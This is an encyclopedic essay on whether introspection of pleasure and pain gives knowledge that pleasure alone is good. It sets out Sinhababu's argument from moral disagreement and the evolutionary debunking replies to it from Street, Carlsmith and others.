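# Introspection of pleasure and pain as a source of knowledge about value

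## What does it mean to know by introspection that pleasure is good?

Some philosophers think people can know through introspection that something is good or bad. On their view, a person who attends to her own pleasure and pain finds that the pleasure is good and the pain is bad. Some go further and claim that no other belief about value has as trustworthy a basis, so pleasure is the only thing people have good reason to call good in itself. Neil Sinhababu and Sharon Hewitt Rawlette have defended versions of this argument.

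Suppose a cook grabs a hot pan and burns her hand. The burn feels bad, and she wants the feeling to stop. Most people would also say it is bad that she is in this state, even apart from consequences such as a ruined dinner. When a man sinks into a hot bath, the warmth feels good, he wants it to go on, and it is good, in a small way, that he is having the experience.

In everyday talk, a word like "awful" or "lovely" can cover how an experience feels, whether someone wants it, and whether it is good or bad. These are different claims, and a person can accept some without accepting the others. Wanting something doesn't guarantee that it is good. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick gave the example of a man who desires champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or revenge when he knows that his true interest lies in reconciliation. A bad feeling also doesn't obviously show that anything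 bad has happened. Someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad can still admit that burns hurt and that people try to stop the pain.

Philosophers disagree about whether the badness of pain lies in the feeling itself or in the sufferer's attitude toward it. Sharon Street holds that pain is a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to get rid of it, and that its badness depends on the creature's evaluative attitudes. Christine Korsgaard similarly holds that the painfulness of pain consists in people's inclination to fight certain sensations. Rawlette disagrees with both in her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, written under her earlier name (Hewitt 2008). She separates the sensations that vary with the injury (a stab feels different from a chemical burn) from a feeling of badness that normally comes with them, and she claims that this feeling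 is bad whatever anyone judges about it. On her view, "it feels bad" and "it is bad" report the same fact about that feeling. The introspective case for hedonism depends on some such link between feeling bad and being bad, and its critics mostly deny that introspection supplies one.

### The terms

Pleasure and displeasure are feeling good and feeling bad in the widest sense. They include moods and emotions as well as bodily sensations, so delight at a friend's success is a pleasure, as is the feeling of a massage, and dread is a displeasure. The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it. Defenders of the argument generally suppose that pleasures, though varied, have something in common in their phenomenal character. They call this hedonic tone, meaning how good or bad an experience feels, and they treat it as a quality that varies by degree.

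Phenomenal introspection means forming beliefs about one's present experience by attending to what it is like. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, gives the example of looking at a lemon. Someone who turns her attention from the fruit to the experience can notice that the yellow is bright, even if she is dreaming the lemon, because her belief is about the experience. For the same reason, introspection cannot establish that there is a lemon on the table, or that an action was wrong. A man who feels guilty about a lie can learn by introspection that his guilt is unpleasant, but if he concludes from the guilt that the lie was wrong, he is using his feeling to judge something outside it. Sinhababu drew largely the same distinction in a 2009 exchange on the blog Love of All Wisdom, whose author had objected that pleasure is itself an emotion and that he could not see how introspecting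 it differed from judging by emotion.

Philosophers differ in how good they claim this access is. Sinhababu requires only that it be reliable, where reliability is the proportion of true beliefs among those a process produces. He compares introspection with eyesight, which people continue to trust even though it goes wrong in poor conditions. Other philosophers appeal to direct acquaintance, an awareness of one's own experience that they say does not involve inference or representation. Psychological evidence that people make mistakes about their own experience is a bigger problem for the acquaintance view than for Sinhababu, who expects some mistakes.

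The cook's pain was useful because it made her let go of the pan. But its intrinsic value is the value it has in itself, apart from its effects, so a pain can be intrinsically bad and still be worth having overall. Examples of useful pains and harmful pleasures therefore do not count against the claim that pleasure is intrinsically good.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Hewitt distinguishes dependence on minds from dependence on judgments, and counts a theory as realist if the facts that make normative judgments true are independent of those judgments. By this definition, a theory can be realist about the badness of pain even though pain could not exist without a mind. The pain of the cook's burn exists only in her experience, but if it is bad, it does not become less bad when she or her employer comes to think otherwise.

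Realists disagree about what value is. Naturalists identify it with some feature of the natural world, much as chemists identify water with H2O, while non-naturalists hold that it is something further. Joe Carlsmith's *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022) counts everything descriptive as natural, including consciousness, even if physics can never account for it. On this definition, both sides can agree that pleasure is natural but disagree about whether its goodness is natural too. Hewitt thinks it is, since she takes intrinsic goodness to be a felt quality. Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023) also treats goodness as natural, concluding that it is identical to pleasure.

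Ethical hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself. Hedonism about well-being is the view that pleasure and displeasure alone determine how well a life goes for the person living it. One can accept the second view and reject the first. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a story about Phoebe, a physicist who has formally refused ever to enter an experience machine, a device that would give her a somewhat more pleasant but illusory life. Her neighbor Allan drugs her and puts her in one anyway. A hedonist about well-being could say that Phoebe is better off in the machine and still condemn Allan, on the ground that her refusal matters in its own right. An ethical hedonist cannot give that reason, because he thinks her refusal can matter only through its effects on somebody's pleasure or displeasure.

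The claim that people seek only pleasure is also psychological. It concerns motives, and nothing about value follows directly from it. Sidgwick conceded that pleasure stimulates the will to sustain or produce it, but he treated whether people ever desire anything else as a further question. Ethical hedonists can accept that people do. For example, they can accept that Phoebe wants to understand physics, and not just to have the pleasure of understanding it.

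### The argument in three steps

Carlsmith, who rejects the argument, reconstructs its general form roughly as follows:

1. People have a distinctive sort of access to the value of pleasure, which they lack to other candidate values.
2. This access escapes the doubts that otherwise trouble moral realism.
3. So people have good reason to be moral realists, but good reason to believe only in the value of pleasure.

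He calls the position meta-ethical hedonism. In *Introspective hedonism*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo uses the title phrase for the narrower claim that people can know the value of pleasure and pain directly by introspection.

The model for step 1 is a person's awareness of color in her own experience. She may be wrong about whether the tomato in front of her is red, since lighting can change how it looks. It is much harder to see how she could be wrong about the red as it appears to her, because there seems to be no difference between how that red looks and how it is. Carlsmith takes defenders of the argument to want the goodness of pleasure to be as plain to the person feeling it as the redness of her red experience.

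The doubts in step 2 have several sources. If value is something beyond the natural world, it is hard to see how it could influence what people believe about it. Naturalists avoid that difficulty but still face extensive moral disagreement, which implies that a great many people are wrong. They also face debunking arguments, which aim to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes had no connection with its truth. If humans have their moral convictions because those convictions helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, the truth of those convictions would be something of a coincidence. Sinhababu uses both disagreement and debunking against moral beliefs in general, then argues that the belief that pleasure is good survives.

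Step 3 is weaker than ethical hedonism, because something might be good without anyone being in a position to know it. Sinhababu accepts this, and recommends doubting other moral facts rather than denying them. In a later essay, Sinhababu says only that pleasure is "probably" the one good thing. Carlsmith adds that answering one objection about moral knowledge would not by itself justify realism. The scheme also fits some defenders better than others. Carlsmith reads Rawlette's case as resting less on special access than on a theory of where the concept of goodness comes from. His own objection to the scheme is that having access to a feeling does not by itself give someone access to its value.

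Carlsmith points out that the argument concerns the source of people's convictions about pleasure and pain, not how obvious they seem. He grants that these convictions are unusually strong, especially about pain. He imagines another neighbor, Wendell, who sees Allan carry Phoebe off and is appalled. Wendell also enjoys a hot bath and judges the enjoyment good. He may well be surer that the kidnapping is wrong than that the enjoyment is good. Defenders of the argument must still hold that his belief about the enjoyment is better founded, because he formed it by attending to the enjoyment itself, whereas the wrongness of what Allan did is not part of Wendell's experience.

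Strength of conviction would do little to help hedonists, since most people feel strongly that other things matter besides pleasure. Sinhababu concedes that hedonism is counterintuitive and expects it to keep feeling wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion looks the same to someone who knows the truth. He says that when he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something pleasant, considers the experience, and becomes convinced again. He is treating the goodness of pleasure as something to observe.

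A value learner is an AI system that estimates what is valuable from data about people instead of being given a fixed goal. If the argument succeeds, its designers have reason to treat people's choices and reports chiefly as evidence of how people feel. But the argument relies on what each person learns by attending to her own experience, and the system has access only to her behavior and words.

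### From Mill to Sinhababu

In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu identifies Francis Hutcheson as an earlier proponent of the idea that feeling teaches people about value. Hutcheson wrote in 1726 that the pleasure in people's perceptions gives them their first idea of natural good.

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill grants that nobody can prove a first principle by reasoning, and observes that for matters of fact we can appeal directly to the senses and to "internal consciousness". He then asks whether the same faculties can decide questions about ends. This is very nearly the modern question, but Mill answered it by appealing to desire. He held that the evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. In the example of the burned hand, his argument would rest on the cook's wanting the pain to stop, not on what she would find by attending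 to it.

Sidgwick, whose book first came out in 1874 and reached its seventh edition in 1907, argued that human life prolonged to eternity would be desirable only for the desirable consciousness that people suppose goes with it. He therefore took "Desirable Consciousness" to be the ultimate good. Whether this is the same thing as pleasure was, for him, a further question, which he thought many of his readers would pass over too quickly. To settle such questions, he asked readers to consult their intuitive judgment after due reflection and then to compare the ordinary judgments of mankind. The later hedonists share his conclusion but not his method, since Sinhababu hopes to do without reflective intuition. Sidgwick's critics T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley also objected that if pleasure is understood as desirable consciousness, it is a tautology to call it the ultimate good. Sidgwick denied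 this. Love of All Wisdom made a similar objection in 2009 to Sinhababu's description of pleasure as "felt goodness".

Sinhababu attributes hedonism's decline in the twentieth century to the view that ethics is fundamentally about reasons for action, which people discover by intuition and not by experience. He holds Sidgwick partly responsible for persuading utilitarians of this view. In a 1990 passage that Sinhababu quotes, Joseph Mendola wrote, by contrast, that each moment of experience presents itself as positive, negative or neutral to some degree, that the positive kind is a degree of intrinsic value, and that all this is objective. In 2006 he described the pleasantness of physical pleasure as a single sensory property, varying in intensity, extent and duration, "which is yet a kind of goodness".

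Rawlette's 2008 dissertation introduced the term "normative qualia" for the felt qualities that she identifies with intrinsic goodness and badness, and defended a full hedonistic utilitarianism. Carlsmith judges her book *The Feeling of Value* (2016) to be the most sustained defense of any view of this kind. A draft of Sinhababu's paper was online by October 2009, when Love of All Wisdom argued with him over it, and the published version appeared in 2024. The Rotman Institute's *Pleasure Fundamentalism* (2024), the announcement of a talk he was to give that September, renames the view and pairs the argument from reliability with another about what all possible moral perceivers should feel.

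Less has been written against the view. Bastian Stern's 2016 Oxford dissertation argued against a close relative of it, and Carlsmith's essay followed in 2022. Carlsmith reported that the view was by then quite common among the utilitarian-minded realists he knew, though few of them had published a developed argument for it.

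## Does moral disagreement leave pleasure's goodness as the only thing we can know?

Sinhababu begins his case for hedonism by arguing that moral disagreement supports moral skepticism, the view that nobody has good reason to hold any moral belief. He then makes an exception for the belief that pleasure is good. Someone who believes in other values can reply that disagreement undermines moral beliefs less than he thinks, or that it also undermines the belief about pleasure.

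### From disagreement to skepticism

The skeptical argument runs to eight lines:

1. Whenever people disagree about morality, at least one of them is wrong.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread.
3. Where error about a subject is widespread, people should keep only the beliefs about it that come from reliable processes.
4. If error about morality is widespread, no reliable process produces moral beliefs.
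5. Error about morality is widespread (from 1 and 2).
6. So people should keep only the moral beliefs that come from reliable processes (from 3 and 5).
7. No reliable process produces moral beliefs (from 4 and 5).
8. So people should give up all their moral beliefs (from 6 and 7).

Sinhababu rejects the conclusion because he thinks line 4 is false. He argues that phenomenal introspection is a reliable process and that it produces the belief that pleasure is good and displeasure bad. Line 6 still applies, so people should keep that belief and whatever follows from it, and give up their other moral beliefs. The argument favors hedonism only if introspection is the only reliable process that produces moral beliefs, since people could also keep the beliefs that any other reliable process gave them.

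J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that differing ways of life explain the variety of moral codes better than faulty perception of objective values does. Sinhababu avoids relying on what best explains moral belief, because colors and numbers are also hard to fit into such explanations, and few people want to stop believing in either. He argues instead from how much error disagreement entails, and people disagree much less about color and arithmetic than about ethics.

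Sinhababu argues that other people's mistakes can count against one's own beliefs. He has no direct evidence that he has an appendix, but he concludes that he does because other people have turned out to have them. Similarly, if human beings generally form moral beliefs badly, each person has reason to think that she does too. A twelfth-century scholar who learned how many incompatible accounts of the universe's origin there were would have done well to suspend judgment, since nobody yet had a reliable way to settle the matter. For the same reason, an investor should doubt his hunches about which stocks will beat the average, unless he has something like inside information.

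### How much error does disagreement imply?

Widespread error can discredit a process only if the process is responsible for a large share of people's beliefs. Suppose that a share *e* of all moral beliefs is false, and that one process produces a share *s* of all moral beliefs. Other processes produce the remaining 1 − *s*. Even if everything they produce is false, they account for at most 1 − *s* of the error, so the process in question must account for at least *e* − (1 − *s*). Dividing by *s* gives the smallest rate at which it can err:

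error rate ≥ (*e* − (1 − *s*)) / *s*

If 50 of 100 moral beliefs are false and one process produced 90 of the 100, at least 40 of those 90 are false, because the other ten beliefs can include at most ten of the errors. The process then has an error rate of at least 44%. There is no such minimum for a process that produced only one of the 100 beliefs, because that belief could be true even if 50 of the other 99 were false. This is why Sinhababu can hold that introspection is reliable even though people are mostly bad at ethics.

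The same arithmetic helps him less if moral intuition is several processes. Suppose there are two, and each produces 45 of the 100 beliefs. The formula then sets no minimum number of errors for either. One could produce only true beliefs if all 50 errors were among the other's beliefs and the remaining ten. Discrediting both would require examining each separately.

The estimate of *e* also depends on how we derive it from disagreement. If people divide evenly over a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong. If they divide 80 to 20, their disagreement shows only that at least 20% are wrong. If five equally popular views exclude one another, as rival religions do, at least 80% of the believers are wrong. But if people agreed on four moral questions out of five and divided evenly on the fifth, their disagreement would show only that at least a tenth of their beliefs were false. A process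 that produced 90% of those beliefs might then have produced no false ones.

Sinhababu admits that he has no precise measure of disagreement, but he points out that people manage with a rough idea of it on other subjects. If 99.9% of botanists agree about some plant, the rest of us should defer to them, and if they are sufficiently divided, we should suspend judgment. He aims only to make it plausible that moral disagreement is wide enough to worry about.

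Sinhababu's most vivid example of moral disagreement comes from the end of the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills the men courting his wife, he and his son Telemachus make twelve servant women help clear away the bodies. Telemachus then hangs the women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors. Nobody in the poem tries to avenge them, and the killings are a small episode in a happy ending. Sinhababu infers that Greek audiences had moral views very unlike those of modern readers. He adds that people have disagreed about slavery, vengeance, the treatment of animals, sexual conduct, gender roles and even genocide, which is commanded in some passages of the Old Testament.

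Some moral disputes may have little to do with fundamental values. Two doctors who both want to heal a patient can disagree about whether to give a drug because they disagree about what it does. Such cases don't support the argument, and many historical disputes may resemble them. Sinhababu replies that people's moral views often shape their factual beliefs. For example, people who already think that men should rule women readily come to believe that women are less intelligent, and people who feel justified in eating meat easily persuade themselves that animals don't suffer much.

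This reply is only partly successful. A slaveholder who argues that the people he owns are less rational than he is seems to grant that it would matter if they were just as rational. His false belief about their minds may well be a rationalization, but he would hardly need one if he thought their minds were irrelevant. So the rationalizations Sinhababu describes are also some evidence of shared principles. Religious commands raise a similar difficulty. A man who kills because he believes a perfectly good creator ordered it may differ from his critics mainly about whether such a creator exists and what he ordered. Sinhababu observes that readers tend to find their existing morality in sacred texts, which is surely true of many, but it doesn't follow that a text never changes anyone's conduct.

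There is also evidence of agreement. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, allows that human evaluative judgments vary enormously but finds strong patterns among the most basic ones. Across times and cultures, people tend to think they have reason to stay alive, help their families, and return good treatment. They also tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that altruists deserve praise. Street's aim is to explain these patterns by natural selection, but they also affect how much moral error we can infer from disagreement.

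Sinhababu replies that people can agree for bad reasons. Perhaps every culture teaches that children should support their elderly parents, but parents have a good deal of control over what children learn about morality, which would explain the agreement whether or not the teaching is true. Sinhababu later argues in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions* (2022) that agreement on one point doesn't protect a belief from doubt if the process that produced it has failed on others. His example is a Christian who believes in the virgin birth. Hindu teaching may never explicitly deny it, but if the Christian's belief comes from the same process as the Hindu beliefs she rejects, she should still doubt it.

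That is reasonable, but it assumes that shared and disputed moral beliefs come from a single process. Nearly everyone may agree that children deserve care because people are good at recognizing this sort of thing, even if they are bad at judging whom it is right to conquer. Any estimate of moral error based on disagreement also has to count the shared beliefs, which lower the amount of error that disagreement implies.

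### Must one party be wrong?

The first line of the argument also has opponents, such as constructivists, who think that people's evaluative attitudes determine what they have reason to do. Street describes a version on which a person has a reason if she would still judge that she has it in reflective equilibrium, that is, after adjusting her judgments and principles until they fit together.

On this view, a Greek nobleman and a modern reader don't contradict each other when each describes his own reasons. They might both be right, because their values might still differ after all the adjusting. But if they argue about whether Telemachus had reason to spare the women, one of them is wrong, because the answer depends on Telemachus's values and they are making opposite claims about those. So constructivists can accept that at least one party errs in many moral disagreements without accepting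 that the error concerns an objective fact, one that holds regardless of what anyone would value on reflection.

Sinhababu sets aside constructivism, which he says he can't do justice to in the paper, and noncognitivism, on which moral judgments aren't beliefs. He assumes that any genuine moral facts must be objective. His argument therefore bears only on what moral realists should believe. Someone who gives up realism because moral disagreement is so widespread, as Mackie did, doesn't need to look for an exception.

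### Intuition, emotion and reflection

Sinhababu must still show that the usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, think that people grasp moral truths by the same rational faculty they use in mathematics and logic, and infer that it is trustworthy in ethics because it is trustworthy in those subjects. Sinhababu replies that a process can be reliable in general and fail on a particular topic. Testimony is usually a good source of belief, but nobody should believe a compulsive gambler about where the roulette ball will land next. If rational intuition produces most moral beliefs, and a great many of those are false, its success in mathematics doesn't make it reliable in ethics.

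Sinhababu himself thinks that moral intuition works through emotion. A person feels guilty about what she did and so comes to believe that it was wrong, much as she comes to believe that the sky is blue because it looks blue to her. As evidence, he cites experiments in which subjects judged unsavory actions more harshly when the questionnaire had irritating typography or the room smelled bad. Because people feel guilt, disgust and admiration about very different things, he thinks this process causes most of their moral mistakes. He thinks they might have had reason to trust it if their emotions had led them to similar conclusions.

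Reflective equilibrium lets people correct their intuitions, but Sinhababu argues that it doesn't escape the skeptical argument from disagreement. If people using it may consider the facts about disagreement, they can work through the skeptical argument and should accept its conclusion. If they may consider only moral judgments and principles, they are reconciling beliefs they should have abandoned, and coherence with such beliefs justifies nothing. Street makes a similar point about reflection in general. People can evaluate a value judgment only by relying on other value judgments, so if natural selection has distorted them all, the judgments people use to correct the others are distorted too.

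A blog post in reply to Street, *moral lottery* (2011), argues that people should work out what to believe by weighing everything they find plausible, including their moral beliefs, and seeing which combination is best overall. They might keep the moral beliefs and revise the principle that threatened them. In the story of Phoebe, for instance, someone may be surer that Allan wronged her by putting her in the experience machine than that people should abandon every belief whose source is unreliable.

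Sinhababu thinks it would be strange to reject his premises on moral grounds, since they concern anthropology, the meaning of moral terms, and the evaluation of evidence. He is right about the anthropology, because the wrongness of what Allan did is no evidence about how much the Greeks disagreed with us. But his third premise is a rule about which beliefs to keep, and he supports it by showing that it gives sensible results about cosmology and the stock market. If those results count in its favor, it is hard to see why an implausible result in ethics shouldn't count against it.

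He has a better reply to those who compare moral skepticism with skepticism about the external world. People may be entitled to ignore the suggestion that they are brains in vats, because nobody has shown that they are. In ethics, he thinks, people have made a vast number of mistakes, and it would be pointless to keep insisting that intuition is reliable. A defender of Phoebe could agree and still keep her own belief, but she would have to claim that it has better support than most moral beliefs and say what that support is.

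Sinhababu trusts conceptual analysis more. He believes people can reliably learn by thinking about what moral terms mean that morality is objective, or that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way. But this knowledge relates concepts to one another without establishing that anything is good. He accepts the view, common since G. E. Moore, that no definition of "good" settles which things are good.

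For Sinhababu, concepts become useful once introspection has given us something to apply them to. If pleasure is good, he thinks it follows that a situation is better, other things being equal, when it contains more pleasure, that an action is better when it helps bring such a situation about, and that people are more virtuous if they desire it. A deontologist, who thinks that some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results, can accept all this and add that duties sometimes outweigh results. Sinhababu's objection is that she has no evidence for these duties, not that she misunderstands moral terms.

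### The case for trusting introspection

In a 2023 essay, Sinhababu restates the argument in three premises. He defines a process's reliability as the probability that a belief it produces is true (R1). He claims that introspection is reliable when it leads people to believe that pleasure is good (R2), and that no other process is independently reliable about morality (R3). A process is independently reliable if it can be reliable without starting from true moral beliefs. Asking a wise friend for moral advice isn't independently reliable, because it works only if her moral beliefs are true, whereas introspection needs only a pleasure to attend to.

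He concludes from these premises that pleasure is probably the only good thing. Even with the "probably", this conclusion goes beyond his earlier recommendation to doubt that other things are good, because a claim can lack support without being improbable.

Sinhababu proposes three ways to judge a belief-forming process without assuming which moral beliefs are true. We can check how well it does on nonmoral subjects, whether it produces beliefs that contradict each other, and whether its history makes it likely to be reliable. He concedes that some other small process might pass these tests. Given the arithmetic, disagreement can't rule such a process out. He says only that nobody has found one, and that finding one would be a breakthrough.

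Someone might argue that disagreement does not discredit careful reflection on very abstract principles, of the sort that Sidgwick asked of his readers. Such reflection produces only a tiny part of what people believe about right and wrong. Whether disagreement discredits it depends on whether it is a separate process or just ordinary intuition applied to an unusual subject. The argument therefore needs a way to tell one process from another, which philosophers have found hard to supply. For example, a man who sees that he has received a letter has used his eyes, but he has also used a process that could be described as "seeing letters or thinking wishfully", which is much less reliable.

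Sinhababu adopts a proposal by James Beebe and Samuel Kampa, who divide processes by their causal structure. On their view, a process is the broadest unified structure whose rate of true belief one can predict statistically. Seeing and wishful thinking work by different mechanisms, so they aren't one process. He adds Jack Lyons's idea that conditions such as brightness, distance and size affect how well a process works. Eyesight is bad at detecting bacteria because they are small, and it does better with *Thiomargarita namibiensis*, a bacterium that can reach three quarters of a millimeter. The subject matter as such makes no difference to the process.

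This gives Sinhababu a criterion that doesn't presuppose hedonism. It also leaves psychologists to settle what produces moral beliefs, and they disagree. He asks, for example, whether the process behind disputes over sexual morality is disgust at sexual practices, disgust in general, or the whole of emotion, and says that only careful research can tell. If several processes are involved, some may be much more reliable than others. The criterion could also count against him. He describes emotional perception as a process in which pleasant feelings about a thing lead people to think it good. A man who enjoys his bath may also be pleased that he is enjoying it. If that is why he thinks the enjoyment is good, his belief comes from the process that Sinhababu distrusts.

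### From loudness to goodness

Suppose that people do use introspection to form the belief that a pleasure is good. They seem to be good at telling by introspection how loud a sound or how bright a color appears to them. Sinhababu argues that this record gives them reason to trust introspection about the goodness of pleasure too. He illustrates the inference with a man called Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after his death in the hope that a future society will revive him. Ed knows that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investments and love, but he insists that it has never misled him about freezing his head. He should expect wishful thinking to be as unreliable there as elsewhere.

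A method's good record in one area is likewise a reason to trust it in another. Galileo's telescope had proved reliable for viewing distant objects on earth, so he had reason to believe what he saw when he turned it on Jupiter. In 1676, Ole Rømer used telescopic observations of one of Jupiter's moons to estimate the speed of light at 214,000 kilometers per second, within 30% of the true figure. Nobody could send a spacecraft to check on the moons until centuries later.

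Sinhababu also gives a case in which a nonmoral failing seems to affect moral judgment. People who have to mark one million on a line between a thousand and a billion often put it about halfway along, when it belongs almost at the beginning. Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 seabirds from an oil spill, and the median answers were $80, $78 and $88. Sinhababu suggests that a poor grasp of large numbers explains both results.

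These examples seem to conflict with what Sinhababu says about roulette, where he denies that testimony's good record on many topics makes the gambler worth believing. The examples are consistent with that denial if a good record gives people reason to trust a process on a new topic until they find evidence that it fails there. Disagreement is such evidence against rational intuition, and Sinhababu holds that there is no comparable evidence against introspection of pleasure.

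However, there may be failures that nobody is in a position to detect. In a footnote, Sinhababu cites Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner's suggestion that the process by which people recognize one another as agents also leads them to believe in gods. He presumes that the belief in gods is false. Yet by his own method, people should trust the process that produces it, since that process is very accurate about human beings. He accepts this result because the method gets the cases of Ed and Galileo right. Anyone who doubts that there are objective values can say that the belief in pleasure's goodness is another such failure.

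The comparison with loudness is also imperfect. When a listener reports that the second of two tones sounded louder, an experimenter can check the report against the tones' energy and other listeners' reports. She can check reports that one drink was more pleasant than another in some similar ways. None of these checks would show whether the greater pleasure was a greater good, so introspection's track record concerns only what experiences feel like.

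Sinhababu allows that if moral properties are abstract, a process that is reliable about concrete things gives no guidance about them. He thinks their abstractness is controversial, and he says that his general method doesn't depend on what moral properties are. That may be true of the general method, but applying it to introspection does depend on what they are. Introspection's accuracy about felt features is a reason to trust it about goodness only if goodness is a feature that an experience can be felt to have.

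A further problem is how confident anyone should be. Sinhababu imagines an urn with 99 red marbles and one green, in a room so dim that his color vision is only 90% reliable. He says that if the marble he picks looks green, he should be less than 90% confident that it is green. If he mistakes either color for the other one time in ten, he should be only about 8% confident. In 1,000 draws, putting the marble back each time, he would on average draw the green marble ten times and see it as green nine times. He would also draw red marbles 990 times and take 99 of them for green. So the marble would be green in only 9 of the 108 draws where it looked green.

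Someone who starts out thinking it very unlikely that anything is objectively good need not become 90% confident that pleasure is good, even if introspection is right nine times out of ten. Sinhababu replies that people have little other evidence on moral questions, so the reliability of a process should largely settle how much they trust its results. But a skeptic usually has some reason for her doubt. She may find it hard to see how objective values could exist in the natural world, and she had that evidence before she introspected on any pleasure.

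### People who think some pleasures are bad

Some people believe certain pleasures are bad, which is puzzling if introspection shows everyone that pleasure is good. Sinhababu considers someone who feels guilt or disgust about sex and thinks both the act and its pleasure are bad. On his account, introspection disposes her to believe that the pleasure is good, but her guilt disposes her more strongly to believe that it is bad. Since guilt belongs to an unreliable process, she should discount it. He can then say that introspection itself never presents pleasure as bad.

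The account is plausible for this person, and one could partly test it. If she lost her guilt and the sex felt the same, she should start to think that the pleasure was good. Some people who leave strict religious communities probably do change their minds in this way. But a critic would predict the same change, and could say that her guilt had made her condemn the pleasure and that, with the guilt gone, she approves of it. To tell the two accounts apart, one would need some sign that a belief comes from introspection, other than its being favorable to pleasure.

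Ascetics are a less serious difficulty than they may seem. A nun who fasts and calls her hunger good because it brings her closer to God might be praising it for what it leads to. She contradicts hedonists only if she thinks the hunger is good in itself or some harmless pleasure is bad in itself. She might hold such a view because of her beliefs about God rather than guilt or disgust. Sinhababu could still say that her belief doesn't come from introspection, but he would have to find fault with her theology too.

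Guilt about pleasure can't so easily explain why some philosophers doubt that pleasure is objectively good. Mackie denied that anything is, and Street thinks that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitudes. There is no reason to suppose that guilt led either of them to these views. They could agree with Sinhababu about how a massage feels and still deny that its pleasantness is an objective value. He would presumably say that they went wrong by relying on theory, and that introspection alone would have given them the right answer. But they reached their views by argument, and he also relies on argument when he asks people to give up the rest of their moral beliefs. So he has to show where their reasoning goes wrong, rather than dismiss their doubts as he dismisses the guilty person's.

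Sinhababu's own evidence that people form the belief by introspection is fairly thin. Besides reporting what he finds when he attends to his own pleasures, he cites two philosophers, Shelly Kagan and Robert Shaver. Kagan wrote that people who are feeling pleasure or pain will find it almost self-evident that pleasure is good and pain is bad. This shows that the belief comes easily to people having the experience, but it could come just as easily if they were reacting to the experience with approval or dislike.

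### The evolutionary route

Evolutionary debunking arguments reach a similar skeptical conclusion without relying on disagreement. They also apply to beliefs that nearly everyone shares, which the argument from disagreement has the most trouble challenging. Richard Joyce offered a debunking argument in 2001. Street directs hers at realism, which she defines as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes.

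Street's premise is that natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value. She thinks that our ancestors inherited simple tendencies, such as a pull toward feeding their young, rather than considered moral opinions, and that these tendencies shaped the judgments people made once they could reflect and speak. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, males might have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for, and human morality would probably have looked very different.

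Street then asks realists how evolution's influence on our value judgments is related to the truths they believe in. If there is no relation, she argues, evolution is like the wind and tides acting on a boat meant to reach Bermuda. The boat might arrive, but only by luck, and by the same reasoning most of our value judgments are probably false. *Moral lottery* grants that realists have to consider themselves lucky, but questions whether they must therefore give up their beliefs.

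Selection might instead have favored ancestors who could recognize evaluative truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. A creature that takes its offspring's danger as a reason to protect them will leave more descendants, whether or not it really is a reason. Much like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, the judgment connects a situation with a useful response, and its truth plays no part in explaining why selection favored it. She considers this account simpler and clearer than the first hypothesis, and better at explaining why people make the particular judgments they do.

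Street extends the argument to naturalists who identify value with some natural property and think the identity holds whatever anyone's attitudes are. She says they have to start from the value judgments they already make to find out which property it is, so evolution will have influenced their answer too. This would apply to a hedonist who concluded from his moral intuitions that goodness is pleasure. Sinhababu hopes to avoid the argument by starting from introspection instead.

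Sinhababu argues that natural selection made introspection accurate. Animals need to perceive their surroundings, he says, and knowing what they are experiencing seems important for that. Those that couldn't tell what their experiences were like would have formed useless beliefs and died without reproducing. The belief that pleasure is good is then a by-product of selection for accuracy about experience in general, since people who are accurate about experience will notice that pleasure is good. It wasn't selected for its own usefulness. Sinhababu concludes that evolutionary arguments can replace the argument from disagreement, because they would undermine other moral beliefs but not this one.

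The biological claim is less secure than he suggests. A frog that snaps at a fly needs accurate information about the fly, but it may not need, or even have, beliefs about what its visual experience is like. Humans do have such beliefs, and they may be accurate, but that could be because people learned to describe their experiences to one another, or for some reason that has little to do with perception.

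Street anticipated replies of this form, in which a realist says that people's grasp of value is a by-product of some other capacity, as their ability to do astrophysics surely is. She asks whether the evolution of that capacity had anything to do with evaluative truth. If it didn't, the grasp of value is a remarkable coincidence, because recognizing independent evaluative truths would presumably take a complex and specialized ability. She finds this about as likely as the human eye arising as an accidental result of selection for something else. If the capacity already included a basic sense of value, the realist has to explain where that sense came from, and has to return to the hypothesis that selection favored creatures who recognized evaluative truths.

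If goodness just is a way that experiences feel, people can recognize it if they can tell how their experiences feel. This gives hedonists an easier way to explain knowledge of value than most realists have, such as those who believe in objective duties of gratitude. But hedonists can use this explanation only if they have already shown that the goodness of pleasure is part of how pleasure feels. Otherwise, selection for accurate introspection would explain why people know that a burn feels awful, but not why they are right to think that the feeling is objectively bad. There is an evolutionary reason for them to think so whether or not it is true, because creatures that regard pain as something to avoid will stay away from fires.

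Other utilitarians have tried to use evolution selectively. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that it undermines the belief that people have special reason to favor themselves or their families, because natural selection would have produced that belief whether or not it was true. They thought that a principle of impartial benevolence survives, since concern for strangers has no such explanation. Guy Kahane had warned in 2011 that arguments of this sort are hard to confine to their intended targets, and in 2014 he put a dilemma to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. If evolution discredits partiality toward one's own family, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which is at least as easy to explain by natural selection. An impartial person would then have nothing left to be concerned about. If the belief about suffering can be defended, partiality may have a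 similar defense.

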